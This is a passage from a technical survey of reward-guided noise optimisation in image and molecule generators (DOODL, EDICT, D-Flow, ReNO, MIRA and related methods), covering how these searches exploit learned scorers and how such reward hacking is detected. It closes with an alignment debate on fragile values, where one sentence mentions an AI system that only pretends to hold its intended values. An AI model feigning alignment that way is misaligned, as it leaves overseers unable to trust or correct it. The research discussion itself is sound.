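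A larger code reproduces the photograph better. StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, normally feeds all its layers the same vector, from a space called W. Many inversion methods instead use a larger space, W+, in which each layer gets its own vector. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) reports that W+ gives the most accurate copies, but that the same edits work less well on them than on codes from W, which is called the distortion–editability trade-off. A likely reason is that W+ contains combinations of vectors that rarely or never occurred in training. With such a combination, the copy can match the photograph's pixels even though changing its code no longer has the usual effect. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) found the same trade-off in experiments that enlarged the space in other ways.

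*Pivotal Tuning* keeps the code in W and adjusts the generator's weights until it reproduces the photograph. The copies are accurate and still editable, but *Robust GAN inversion* (2023) warns that changing the weights can make the images less realistic unless a strong penalty limits the change.

A flow needs none of this, because running it backwards recovers every pixel, including the arm and the background. It recovers adversarial examples just as exactly. Dombrowski and colleagues found that their adversarial faces were very close to the original photographs in pixel space but much farther away in the flow's noise space. A search in noise space can still reach such images, but it has to move farther to do so.

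## Optimising the starting noise: DOODL and D-Flow

Diffusion models generally make better images than the flows and GANs of the previous section. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise alone determines the finished image, so an optimiser can search that noise as it would search a GAN's code. This is difficult because every gradient has to pass back through all the sampling steps, and each step is a full pass through a large network. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) did it with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, using a method they called Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL).

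### How DOODL works

DOODL keeps the generator, the scorer and the text prompt fixed, and changes only the noise:

1. Draw random noise.
2. Run all 50 sampling steps to get a finished image.
3. Compute the reward on that image.
4. Send the gradient back through the scorer and all 50 steps to the noise.
5. Change the noise slightly in the direction that raises the reward, and return to step 2.

The scorer therefore rates only finished images, whereas in one-step guidance it rates a blurry estimate of the clean image. For the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", Wallace and colleagues show that at high noise this estimate can differ greatly from the image that 50 steps produce. A gradient that improves the estimate may then not improve the final image. DOODL also starts again from the noise in every round, so it can revise the early steps based on the final image, whereas guidance goes through each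 step only once.

Optimising the starting noise takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation through a layer uses its inputs, and a computer normally keeps every intermediate result until the backward pass. For 50 steps of a leading diffusion model, Wallace and colleagues put the total at nearly a terabyte, or about 20 gigabytes per step. The computer could discard these results and recalculate them, but if it stores none of them, the backward pass takes about 50 times as much computation.

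### EDICT, an invertible sampler

Their solution was a sampler that can run backwards exactly, so that the computer can work out each step's input from its output. An ordinary deterministic sampler can't do this. Each of its steps has the form

x_new = αx + β n(x)

where n(x) is the noise that the network predicts in x, and α and β are fixed numbers for that step. To recover x from x_new one needs n(x), which the network can't calculate without x. The usual workaround, called DDIM inversion after the sampler it reverses, substitutes n(x_new). This is nearly right for a single step, but the errors build up over many.

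Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, avoid the approximation by denoising two copies of the noise, x and y, which start out identical. Each copy uses the noise that the network predicts in the other:

x_new = αx + β n(y)
y_new = αy + β n(x_new)

In the backward direction, we know x_new and y_new, so we can solve the second line for y and then the first line for x without estimating anything.

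Over 50 steps the two copies can drift apart and give distorted images. EDICT therefore mixes them after each step, replacing x with 0.93x + 0.07y and then y with 0.93y + 0.07 times the new x. This multiplies the gap between them by 0.93² ≈ 0.865. The mixing is reversible, but reversing it divides the gap by 0.865 each time, which widens it about 1,400 times over 50 steps. Tiny rounding errors grow too, so the method needs high-precision arithmetic.

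An invertible sampler can also find the starting noise for a real photograph. Wallace and colleagues recovered the noise for 5,000 photographs from the COCO data set, ran the sampler forwards again and measured the mean squared error of the reconstructions, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. The error was 0.015 with EDICT, all of it from the autoencoder that Stable Diffusion uses to compress images. It was 0.030 with DDIM inversion without a caption, and 0.420 with a caption at full strength. Running EDICT forwards with a changed caption edits the photograph. One such edit changed a dog's breed and left the writing in the picture readable.

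EDICT needs twice as many network evaluations as DDIM, and *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023), which points this out, proposes an exact method that needs fewer. *Rex* (2025) cites a proof that the error in each EDICT step shrinks only in proportion to the step size. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps, so the total error might not shrink at all. *Rex* calls EDICT "generally unsuitable in practice".

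DOODL may not need EDICT to save memory. According to *DITTO* (2024), a paper on steering music generators, DOODL's official code doesn't use EDICT's invertibility. It stores the input of each sampling step and recalculates everything else, a standard technique called checkpointing. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, so 50 pairs of these inputs take up less than 10 megabytes. This approach requires four times as many network evaluations as ordinary backpropagation, because EDICT's second copy doubles the number and the recalculation doubles it again. The later methods in this section use checkpointing with an ordinary sampler.

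### Safeguards

Plain gradient ascent on the noise was not enough to give realistic images. Wallace and colleagues added several safeguards.

| Safeguard in each round | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| average the two copies of the noise | copies that drift apart and spoil the image |
| rescale the noise to its original length | noise of a length the generator never saw in training |
| limit each value of the gradient to 0.001 | unstable updates dominated by a few extreme values |
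| add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | unstable and unrealistic images |
| score 16 random crops of the image | patterns that work only at exact pixel positions |

DOODL limits the gradient to 0.001, which is small compared with the noise it adds, but its momentum carries 90% of each update over into the next. A gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to 0.01 per round and can move a value by about 0.9 over 100 rounds, while the random changes add up to only about 0.1. A gradient that keeps changing sign moves the value less than the random changes do. The added noise may therefore filter out directions that raise the reward only for one exact setting of the starting noise.

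Wallace and colleagues didn't test the safeguards one at a time, so we don't know which of them matter most. Rescaling, for instance, controls the length of the noise but not its structure, so the noise can still end up looking non-random.

### DOODL against one-step guidance

The first test was whether guidance from classifiers trained on birds, dog breeds or aircraft could improve Stable Diffusion's images of subjects it renders badly, such as rare bird species. The table shows how guidance changed the FID between generated images and real photographs of the same class. A negative change is an improvement.

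| Change in FID per class | Birds | Dogs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL | −3.2% | −5.3% | −0.4% |
| one-step guidance | +6.1% | +0.27% | +13.7% |

One-step guidance made the images less similar to the real ones in all three cases, while DOODL made them slightly more similar. The generated images came from only four random seeds, so the 0.4% for aircraft could easily be due to chance. Wallace and colleagues suggest that aircraft are hard because the types differ in subtle structural details, with little colour or texture to guide the search.

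The second test used CLIP as the scorer and prompts from DrawBench, a set designed to be difficult for image generators. Five people compared DOODL's image with another method's, and an image counted as a success if most of them thought it matched the prompt better or that both matched. On a group of strange prompts from Reddit, DOODL's success rate was 11.3% higher than unguided Stable Diffusion's and 6% higher than one-step guidance's. Its CLIP scores were 2.6% higher than those of one-step guidance on these prompts, and 3.1% higher on a group that tests how well a generator combines concepts. These scores were computed with a separately trained CLIP network, but its training data overlapped with that of the CLIP network used as the scorer.

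DOODL had no clear advantage over one-step guidance when the reward was an "aesthetic score", a single number computed from CLIP's image vector. People preferred DOODL's images to unguided ones in 58% of 128 comparisons and the unguided images in 31%. Against one-step guidance, the split was 48% to 45%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the aesthetic score depends mostly on vivid colour and contrast, which a rough gradient can raise just as well. They also found that DOODL deformed objects more often than one-step guidance. DOODL's gradient is more accurate, but it can push the image further for a small gain in score.

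DOODL did better at editing real photographs. It used EDICT to find the noise behind 96 COCO photographs and then optimised that noise for the aesthetic score. Five people judged whether each edit kept the content and made the picture more appealing, and DOODL's edits did both considerably more often than those from one-step guidance.

In the hardest test, the reward was similarity to a photograph of a particular dog, and the prompt put "a dog" somewhere new, such as at the Acropolis. Most raters recognised the dog in the right setting in 14% of DOODL's images, compared with 1% for one-step guidance and 2% with no guidance. DOODL took five times as many rounds here as in the other experiments.

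These comparisons favour DOODL in one respect, because each round takes at least as much computation as generating a new image. A fairer baseline would have been best-of-n with the same amount of computation, which Wallace and colleagues did not include.

### The covariance formula

DOODL was based on the expectation that changes to the noise would be more meaningful than changes to the pixels, because this had been true of GANs. D-Flow (Ben-Hamu et al.) gives a mathematical reason for this and applies the same kind of search to flow and diffusion models in general.

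As with the older generators, a small gradient step on the starting noise z moves the image by η J Jᵀ ∇r(x), where J is the derivative of the finished image with respect to z. What is new is a formula for J. A flow model's sampler goes from noise level t to t − h by taking a weighted average of the current point and the one-step clean estimate:

x_(t−h) = (1 − h/t) x_t + (h/t) x̂_0(x_t)

With an exact denoiser, the derivative of the clean estimate is (1 − t)/t² times Cov[x_0 | x_t], the covariance of the clean images that could lie behind x_t. The whole step therefore multiplies a small change in x_t by the matrix

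(1 − h/t) I + ( h(1 − t)/t³ ) Cov[x_0 | x_t]

and J is the product of these matrices over all the steps. Each one strengthens the directions in which the possible images differ, relative to those in which they agree. In the last step h equals t, so the first term vanishes, and a change can survive only in directions where the possible images still differ.

*Spanning Diffusion and Flow-based Posterior Sampling via Exact Gaussian Conditioning* (Deveney, Bogensperger and Wong, 2026) describes J Jᵀ as, to a first approximation, the covariance of the finished image when a little random noise is added to z. So the search moves the image most easily in the ways that random changes to z would move it.

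A case with two coordinates shows how far this helps. Suppose the data are pairs of independent, normally distributed numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An exact flow model then just scales the noise:

x = (z_1, 0.1 z_2)

If the reward is x_1 + 10x_2, its gradient with respect to x is (1, 10), so gradient ascent on x moves mostly along x_2, the direction in which the data hardly vary. In terms of z, the reward is z_1 + z_2, so gradient ascent on z moves z along (1, 1), which moves x along (1, 0.1).

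To raise the reward by 2, ascent on x changes the second coordinate by about 0.2, or two standard deviations, and barely changes the first. Ascent on z changes each coordinate by one standard deviation, which gives an ordinary data point. But to raise the reward by 20, ascent on z has to move both coordinates by ten standard deviations, and no real data point looks like that. With a more extreme scorer, ascent on z would produce unnatural points at a smaller reward increase. If the reward gradient is (1, 1000), ascent on z moves x along (1, 10), the same direction that ascent on x took with the milder scorer. Optimising z makes the unnatural direction 100 times weaker relative to the natural one, but doesn't remove it.

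Guidance filters the gradient in a similar way, but each step uses the covariance at only one noise level, and late in sampling this filter removes almost nothing. In a noise search, every gradient passes through all the noise levels, so in the two-coordinate example the filter is equally strong in every round.

The formula assumes a perfectly trained model. A real denoiser approximates the average clean image, and its derivative can be wrong even where its output is nearly right, because training compares only outputs, not derivatives. J then also contains directions introduced by the network's errors.

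The formula also assumes plain gradient steps, but D-Flow's experiments used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the loss's curvature and rescales its steps to match. Newton's method, the ideal version of this approach, takes the same step in x whether it optimises x directly or a linear rescaling of x, so J Jᵀ would cancel out completely in the two-coordinate example, provided the reward is curved, as Newton's method requires. L-BFGS only approximates Newton's method, but it may undo part of the filtering.

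### Damaged photographs

Ben-Hamu and colleagues tested D-Flow mainly on restoring images. The generated image is damaged in the same way as the photograph being restored, and the reward measures how closely the two damaged images match. In one demonstration, the search started from a generated picture of a bulbul, a kind of songbird, and had to match 90% of the pixels of a different picture. The intermediate images looked like various species of bulbul. Ascent on the pixels would have faded one picture into the other.

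The main tests compared D-Flow with three other methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs of 128 × 128 pixels. The other methods used the same generator as D-Flow or a similar one.

| Task | FID, D-Flow | FID, best of the other three | D-Flow's minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| fill in a missing square | 4.14 | 5.40 | 10 |
| double the width and height | 2.50 | 3.05 | 12.5 |
| remove blur | 2.37 | 1.62 | 15.5 |
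| missing square, with noise | 4.76 | 6.25 | 4 |
| doubling, with noise | 4.26 | 4.38 | 2.5 |
| blur, with noise | 5.35 | 4.84 | 3.5 |

D-Flow had the best FID in four of the six tasks. But it was very slow, even though its sampler used only six network evaluations per image. With large text-to-image models, one image could take 30 to 40 minutes.

The noisy tasks took less time because the group stopped the search earlier, once the image matched the damaged photograph as closely as the known amount of noise allowed. A longer search would have started to reproduce the noise. The filter alone doesn't prevent this, because an invertible generator can produce any image, including a noisy one. The group also gave the search a good start by mixing some of the noise recovered from the damaged photograph into the random starting noise.

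Newer methods outperform D-Flow on most such tasks. When Deveney and colleagues removed noise from photographs of cats, D-Flow's squared error was roughly four times that of their own method, and some of its restored images had visible noise. When the task was to fill in randomly deleted pixels, however, D-Flow's results were closest to the originals on a measure of perceived similarity. On MRI scans, D-Flow took 312 seconds per image, compared with 7 for Deveney's method, which doesn't backpropagate through the network. *P-Flow* (2026) attributes instability as well as computational cost to the long chain of derivatives, and uses a simpler substitute for the gradient.

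Parikh, Chen and Wang (2026), in *D-Flow SGLD*, compared noise search with step-by-step guidance on problems whose correct answers they could calculate. The data were points along an S-shaped curve or two crescents, and each method had to generate the points that fitted a measurement. In all four tests, D-Flow's points were about 1.4 to 2.4 times closer to the correct distribution than those from guidance. Guidance pushed many points visibly off the curve, while D-Flow kept most on it, except where the search had driven the noise to improbable values. D-Flow was again much slower, needing an estimated 12,000 seconds for 100 solutions of a harder physics problem, compared with about 1,100 for guidance.

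### Optimising a learned reward

Restoration is an easy test of whether a generator prevents adversarial results, since the undamaged photograph already has a near-perfect reward. Using a network's prediction as the reward is a harder test. Ben-Hamu and colleagues included such a case with a flow model that generates small molecules. They optimised its starting noise, searching for molecules that a network predicted would have a chosen value of a property, such as polarisability or heat capacity.

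By the predictor's measurements, the results were far better than those of models trained for the task. For polarisability, the average error was 1.39, against 2.37 for the best of the others. But the share of molecules in which every atom had the right number of bonds fell from 72.1% without optimisation to 59.0% with it. The measured reward improved while the molecules became less realistic. The predictor that guided the search also judged the results, so the lower error is weak evidence that the molecules really had the right properties. (The error was about the same for stable and unstable molecules, so the unstable ones don't account for the improvement.)

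### Why not maximise likelihood as well?

Some of the searches in the previous section also rewarded images for high probability density. Ben-Hamu and colleagues doubt that this helps, because their model gave a higher density to the photograph with the blacked-out square than to the intact one.

The most probable single outcome can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that one of them almost always occurs, and 100 heads practically never does. Similarly, each pixel of a plain black square is easy to predict from the ones around it, which probably explains the square's high density, while the density for fur or leaves has to be spread over a vast number of arrangements.

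The same thing happens in noise space. The density of normally distributed noise is highest when every value is zero, so a penalty on improbable noise pulls the search towards that point. But noise for a 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values, and when it is drawn at random its length is nearly always close to √49,152 ≈ 222. Ben-Hamu and colleagues therefore penalise unusual lengths. They needed such a penalty only for the noisy restoration tasks. For molecules, they rescaled the noise after each step, and elsewhere they relied on the search itself to keep the images realistic.

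### Searching for a classifier's mistakes

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) uses the same kind of search to find what image classifiers respond to. It optimises Stable Diffusion's starting noise and the text inputs at each sampling step, so the search has more freedom than in DOODL or D-Flow.

One of their experiments compares the result with that of an earlier method that optimises pixels. Researchers had identified a neuron in a ResNet-50 classifier that affects the class "fiddler crab" but seems to respond to the background. On one photograph of a crab, the neuron's activation was 2.24, and the classifier gave "fiddler crab" a probability of 0.93.

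| Version of the photograph | Neuron's activation | Probability of "fiddler crab" |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| neuron raised by changing pixels | 9.76 | 0.00 |
| neuron raised with DiG-IN | 5.74 | 0.99 |
| neuron lowered with DiG-IN | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The pixel method reached the highest activation, but mostly by adding artificial patterns, and the classifier no longer recognised the image as a crab. DiG-IN added sand around the crab to raise the activation and removed sand to lower it. The crab itself hardly changed, so the classifier was relying heavily on the sand.

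Augustin and colleagues also changed photographs so that a classifier would assign them to a different class. In a user study, people rated 76% of these images as realistic, compared with 40% for an older method based on guided diffusion. The generator's faults still appear in the results. The appendix to *DiG-IN* shows badly formed hands and feet, and one attempt to produce a Clumber spaniel gave a picture of a person, because Stable Diffusion doesn't associate the word "Clumber" with dogs.

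In another experiment, they looked for images that CLIP confidently assigned to a class and an ordinary ImageNet classifier did not. For "waffle iron", the search produced only waffles. For "wooden spoon", it produced a spoon on a wooden table, and for "space bar", the words "space bar" against a background of stars. CLIP seems to respond to the separate parts of a class name. They then found real photographs of waffles and of spoons on wooden tables, and CLIP misclassified them in the same way. CLIP also labelled 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge".

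Like the on-manifold examples of Stutz and colleagues, the waffles are realistic images that the scorer gets wrong.

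## When the optimised noise stops looking like noise

During training, a generator receives only starting noise whose values are independent and normally distributed. A search can change the noise until it no longer resembles this, and the generator may then produce images as strange as those from pixel-space ascent. DOODL's rescaling prevents only changes in the noise's length.

### Why noise has a typical length

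If d independent values each have mean 0 and variance 1, their squares average 1, so the squared length of the list averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The length is therefore close to √d and varies by only about 0.7, however large d is. SDXL-Turbo, a generator that makes an image in a single pass, takes 16,384 such values, so its noise is about 128 long and practically never shorter than 124 or longer than 132.

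The density at the all-zero input is e^(d/2) times as high as at a typical point, but there is very little room around it. The room at a distance r from zero grows as r^(d−1), so the probability of a length r is proportional to

r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2)

This expression is highest at r = √(d−1). For SDXL-Turbo, halving the length from 128 to 64 multiplies the density by e^6,144 but divides the volume available at that length by about e^11,356.

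A list in which every value is 1 also has a length of exactly √d, but no generator was trained on it. Checking the spread of the values as well doesn't solve the problem, because sorting a noise sample from lowest to highest turns it into a smooth ramp without changing its length, mean or variance. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) shows a similar case, in which the starting input contains a visible letter A and a penalty on length does nothing to remove it.

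A pattern can also be far too strong without being visible. How strongly a noise sample contains any pattern fixed in advance follows the standard bell curve, so the strength nearly always lies between −4 and 4. Turning SDXL-Turbo's noise 5 degrees towards the pattern leaves the noise's length at 128 and its cosine similarity to the original at 0.996, but raises the pattern's strength to about 128 × sin 5° ≈ 11.

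### ReNO

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the computation that DOODL and D-Flow need by optimising the noise of one-step generators. Each gradient step passes back through the generator only once, and the scorer still rates a finished image. The method takes 10 to 50 gradient steps, or 20 to 50 seconds, per image. It adds several rewards together, which makes it harder to exploit the mistakes of any one scorer, and it penalises noise vectors of unusual length.

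ReNO raised scores by more than 20% in some cases on two tests of how well images match detailed prompts. With it, the small generator SD2.1-Turbo came close to DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3, two leading generators of the time. ReNO also did better than many-step generators with the same amount of computation, and people's ratings improved too. Later researchers have mostly used ReNO as a baseline, often with a single reward, which removes one of its two safeguards.

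### Direct Noise Optimization and MIRA

Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), another method from 2024, has a stricter penalty based on the mean and covariance of short stretches of the noise, which would detect both the constant list and the sorted ramp. But DNO can also adjust more numbers, because it can optimise the fresh noise that some samplers add at every step. With 100 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, that comes to about 1.6 million numbers, twice the number of colour values in the finished image.

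*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that DNO hacks several rewards despite its penalty. When the prompt was for a fly and the reward was an aesthetic score, the score rose but the picture no longer showed a fly. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost completely black images that left out the white cat in the prompt.

They argue that no limit on the noise can prevent this, because two nearly identical noise inputs can give very different images. Their pictures illustrate the point better than their proof does. The proof treats the generator as a simple linear process with added randomness, in which the KL divergence between the two distributions of images is

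constant × (distance between the two noise inputs)²

The constant depends on the generator and can be arbitrarily large. But it is fixed for any given generator, so in this example, close enough noise does give close images.

MIRA therefore penalises changes in the images instead of the noise. Its loss is

−r(x) + β · KL( images from z ‖ images from z_0 )

where z_0 is the original noise. Nobody can compute this divergence for a large generator, so MIRA replaces it with S(z_0) − S(z). Here S adds up the squared length of ∇log p_t, the direction towards more probable images, over all the sampling steps, with a weight for each step. This is a loose substitute. Unlike a KL divergence, S(z_0) − S(z) can fall below zero, in which case it rewards a change. Zhai and colleagues put the small negative values in their measurements down to sampling error, but nothing in the formula rules them out.

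The penalty still had a clear effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 animal prompts.

| Method | Aesthetic score (the target) | CLIP similarity to the prompt | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.37 | not reported | 0.04 |
| best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 1.6 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 5 |

MIRA matched the prompts best, but it raised the aesthetic score less than choosing the best of 50 ordinary images did, and it took three times as long. Much of its protection may come from how little it optimises. It does better when the generator rarely produces high-reward images. With brightness as the reward, it raised the score from −0.12 to 0.81, while the best of 50 images reached 0.11.

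A hundred volunteers compared images from MIRA and DNO, both optimised for the aesthetic score, and chose MIRA's about 80% of the time. On the larger generator SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, MIRA's share was only 56%. On SDXL-Turbo, 63% of choices favoured MIRA over ReNO.

### Making each step look like noise

Hwang and Sung use a stricter test of noise, based on the Fourier transform, which splits the noise into waves of different frequencies. In genuine noise, the waves are about equally strong on average at every frequency. A smooth ramp or a large letter in the noise makes a few of the low-frequency waves much stronger than the rest.

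The method divides the waves into blocks of 16 and gives every block the same total strength and total squared strength that genuine noise has on average. A single wave can then hold at most 7.2 of its block's total squared strength of 16. In every round, the method replaces both the noise and the reward gradient with the nearest lists that meet these conditions, so each step also looks like noise. The correction takes 0.04% of the running time and hardly alters genuine noise. In a million samples, the cosine similarity between the noise and its corrected version never fell below 0.988.

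The method was tested on FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, with the aesthetic score as the target and PickScore as a check. The table includes only results in which PickScore did not get noticeably worse.

| Method | Gradient steps | Aesthetic score | PickScore | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5.99 | 0.219 | – |
| ReNO | 200 | 7.06 | 0.219 | 232 |
| DNO's penalty | 200 | 7.02 | 0.218 | 255 |
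| Hwang and Sung | 60 | 7.12 | 0.220 | 70 |
| Hwang and Sung | 200 | 8.91 | 0.220 | 232 |

The method is much faster than the penalties, but PickScore hardly moved while the aesthetic score rose by almost three points. The images may have become more attractive in a way that PickScore doesn't measure, or the aesthetic score may have risen without the images really improving. The aesthetic score of 8.91 is close to the 9.04 at which DNO was producing hacked images, though the two methods were tested on different generators.

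This test also has a gap, because it fixes how strong the waves are but not where their peaks fall. If all the waves in FLUX's 65,536 values peaked at the same place, the input would still pass, even though they would add up to a spike of about 227 in a list whose values normally stay between −5 and 5. The positions of the waves can also carry a picture, since one of the earlier feature-visualisation methods draws by changing only these positions. Hwang and Sung's results don't suggest that the search finds such inputs, but any short list of tests will accept some inputs that aren't noise.

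### Searching without gradients

Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, do without the reward gradient and need only the reward itself:

1. Spend about a fifth of the budget on random noise inputs, and keep the best few as centres.
2. Make new candidates by randomly changing some of the values in each centre, within a box of limited width.
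3. Widen a centre's box by half after three successes, and shrink it by the same factor after three failures.
4. Move the centres to the best inputs found so far, and return to step 2.

With 400 images per prompt, the method raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average ImageReward from −0.16 to 1.62. Choosing the best of 400 random images gave 1.44, or 90% of the improvement. OC-Flow, a gradient-based method, reached 0.42 and took longer.

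Searching without gradients makes narrow adversarial directions hard to find. Even if the reward were linear in the noise, 400 random changes to 16,384 values would recover only about 2.4% of the gradient's squared length (400/16,384). This also slows genuine improvement. The search also compares inputs some distance apart, so it tends to miss rewards that are high only at one exact setting.

The size of the changes still matters. Schweiger and colleagues saw noise in the images once the box was wider than about 1.6, but when they changed only 5% of the values, boxes as wide as 6.4 worked. The length of the noise vector may explain both limits. Without rescaling, changing every value within a box of width 1.6 would make the vector about 10% too long, and changing 5% of them within a box of width 6.4 would make it about 8% too long.

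Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, estimate a direction from a few random trials. With far fewer trials than noise values, most of the estimate is random error. When they used such estimates in an ordinary search, the errors drove the noise away from its normal length and the images fell apart. Their method therefore updates direction and length separately. The direction moves along the surface of a sphere, while a separate rule pulls the length ρ back towards √(d−1) through the term

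(d − 1)/ρ − ρ

which is positive when the noise is too short and negative when it is too long. The method also adds randomness, and occasionally jumps to completely fresh noise if the new reward is high enough.

Chang and Ye ran two tests on SDXL-Turbo. In the first, they optimised ImageReward and used PickScore as the check, and in the second they swapped the two. ORIGEN follows the reward gradient, as ReNO does, but aims to sample from the reward-tilted distribution.

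| Method | ImageReward (target) | PickScore (check) | PickScore (target) | ImageReward (check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.05 | 22.88 | 21.54 | 0.53 |
| best-of-n | 1.69 | 23.28 | 23.19 | 0.89 |
| ReNO | 1.74 | 22.96 | 25.10 | 0.78 |
| ORIGEN | 1.82 | 21.18 | 24.23 | 0.93 |
| Chang and Ye | 1.81 | 23.36 | 23.46 | 1.03 |

ReNO raised PickScore by far the most, but its ImageReward was lower than with best-of-n. ORIGEN reached the highest ImageReward, but its PickScore fell below that of unoptimised images. PickScore also fell when ReNO was used on another generator, DMD2, from 21.43 to 20.99. ImageReward rose in every row of the second test, so some of the gains from following gradients are real, but a good part of them appears only on the target reward. Chang and Ye's method did best on both checks, though its PickScore was only 0.08 higher than best-of-n's.

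### Learning a distribution of noise

All these methods search again for every image. Two methods from late 2026 instead train a second network that turns ordinary noise into better noise, and leave the generator unchanged. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, start from the fact that reweighting the noise can replace reweighting the images. If each noise input z becomes more common in proportion to

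exp( r(G(z)) / α )

then so does the image G(z) that comes from it. Passing the reweighted noise through the frozen generator therefore gives exactly the reward-tilted distribution.

Learning a distribution also makes it possible to penalise KL divergence from normal noise. This divergence can't be measured for a single noise input, so ReNO and DNO have to rely on tests such as length. If a network pushed every input 11 units along the same pattern, as in the 5-degree turn, the divergence would be 11²/2, or about 60, even if the length never changed. Shin and colleagues train their network with an approximation of this penalty.

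On SD-Turbo, their network raised the aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.46 and took 0.15 seconds per image. ReNO reached 6.52 in 2.4 seconds, and choosing the best of 32 images reached 6.57 in 2.5 seconds. They also compared their method with Flow-GRPO, which trains the generator's own weights on the reward. With a four-step generator, Flow-GRPO also raised the target reward, but the ImageReward score and the variety of the images fell substantially. Their method, which keeps the generator frozen, preserved both better.

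Shin and colleagues saw a larger difference with a generator of protein structures, where the reward favoured a varied mix of structural elements. They checked whether some sequence of amino acids could plausibly fold into each structure. None of the structures passed after training with Flow-GRPO, but many did with the noise network. They acknowledge that their method can't find good outputs that the frozen generator never produces.

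Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, train a network to predict a correction μ(z) for each noise input. They add the correction, scaled by η, and some fresh noise with standard deviation σ, then rescale the result to the original length. They prove that the KL divergence from normal noise is at most

η² / (2σ²) × the average of ‖μ(z)‖²

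so penalising the size of the corrections also limits the divergence. During training, the network tries several corrections to the same noise and learns from which ones score higher.

One correction per image raised SDXL-Turbo's ImageReward score from 0.76 to 1.02. The best of 800 images scored 1.20, and the best of 50 corrected images scored 1.44, so learning better noise and selecting among its results worked well together.

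### How to tell whether the reward was hacked

A held-out reward is one that the search doesn't optimise, like the checks in the tables above. It detects hacking only if its mistakes differ from the target's. Suppose each reward is the sum of an image's quality, an error that both scorers share and an error of its own:

target = quality + shared error + target's own error

check = quality + shared error + check's own error

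If the search lowers the quality by 1 and raises the shared error by 2, both rewards rise by 1. A rise in the check score is therefore weak evidence of improvement when the two scorers are closely related. A fall is stronger evidence of a decline, because the search was not optimising for a lower check score.

The aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore used in these experiments all derive from CLIP, so Hwang and Sung's comparison of the aesthetic score with PickScore is not a very independent check. Chang and Ye's pairing of PickScore with ImageReward is more independent, but even scorers with different origins are trained on similar votes on similar images, so they can fail to penalise the same flaws. Schweiger and colleagues show images that miss the point of the prompt and still get high scores from ImageReward or HPSv2.

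A held-out reward is also less useful as a check when researchers use it to choose which results to report, as Hwang and Sung did with PickScore. Optimising against more scorers, as ReNO does, leaves fewer to hold out.

Some tests have less in common with the rewards being optimised. Kim, Kim and Ye trained a correction network for the generator SANA-Sprint on the same four rewards as ReNO (ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity) and tested it with GenEval's object detectors. The score rose from 0.67 to 0.70. This gain is better evidence that the images matched their prompts, but GenEval measures little else. Liang and colleagues' generator scored 0.98 on it even though its images had missing backgrounds.

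Schweiger and colleagues checked their results without a learned scorer. As in D-Flow's molecule test, they optimised predicted chemical properties and then counted each atom's bonds. Without optimisation, 88.3% of molecules were stable, compared with 85.7% with their search and 68.0% with OC-Flow. A molecule can't pass this check by exploiting a network's mistakes, but the check doesn't show whether the predicted properties are right.

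For images, the closest equivalent is to ask people to compare optimised images with unoptimised ones. Zhai and colleagues had volunteers choose between images from MIRA and other optimisation methods, which doesn't show whether optimising helped at all. To test that, they asked GPT-4o, a model that reads images and text, to compare optimised images with unoptimised ones. With the aesthetic score as the target, it preferred MIRA's image to the unoptimised one for 27 of the 45 prompts and DNO's for 19, and neither result is clearly different from a tie. They also instructed GPT-4o to avoid overly vivid colours and extreme sharpening, which are typical signs of a hacked aesthetic score, so its choices partly reflect what they already expected hacking to look like.

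## The dispute over the most face-like image

People can usually tell at a glance whether an optimised image shows what it should, but the plans of an AI system that optimises for a goal in the wider world are much harder to judge. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make such systems pursue what people want, have therefore argued about what image networks suggest about learned goals. Some point to generators, which draw convincing faces, and others to scorers, which rate noise highest.

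### Noses and boredom

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued that human value is fragile. If an AI system's model of what people want left out only their dislike of boredom, the system might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated again and again.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk), replies that networks trained on examples don't make this kind of mistake. She argues that faces are fragile in the same sense as human values are said to be, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values might forget boredom. But a website of GAN-generated faces almost never shows one with a missing part, although she did once see a face made of neon green goo. She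 suspects that people formed their view of fragile values in 2009 and haven't reconsidered it since deep learning became better than people at learning what faces look like.

She writes d for the distance between the values people try to teach a system and the values it learns. People's values already differ, so the future may turn out well even if d is not zero, and more training data should reduce d. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended values, because its real values could be almost anything.

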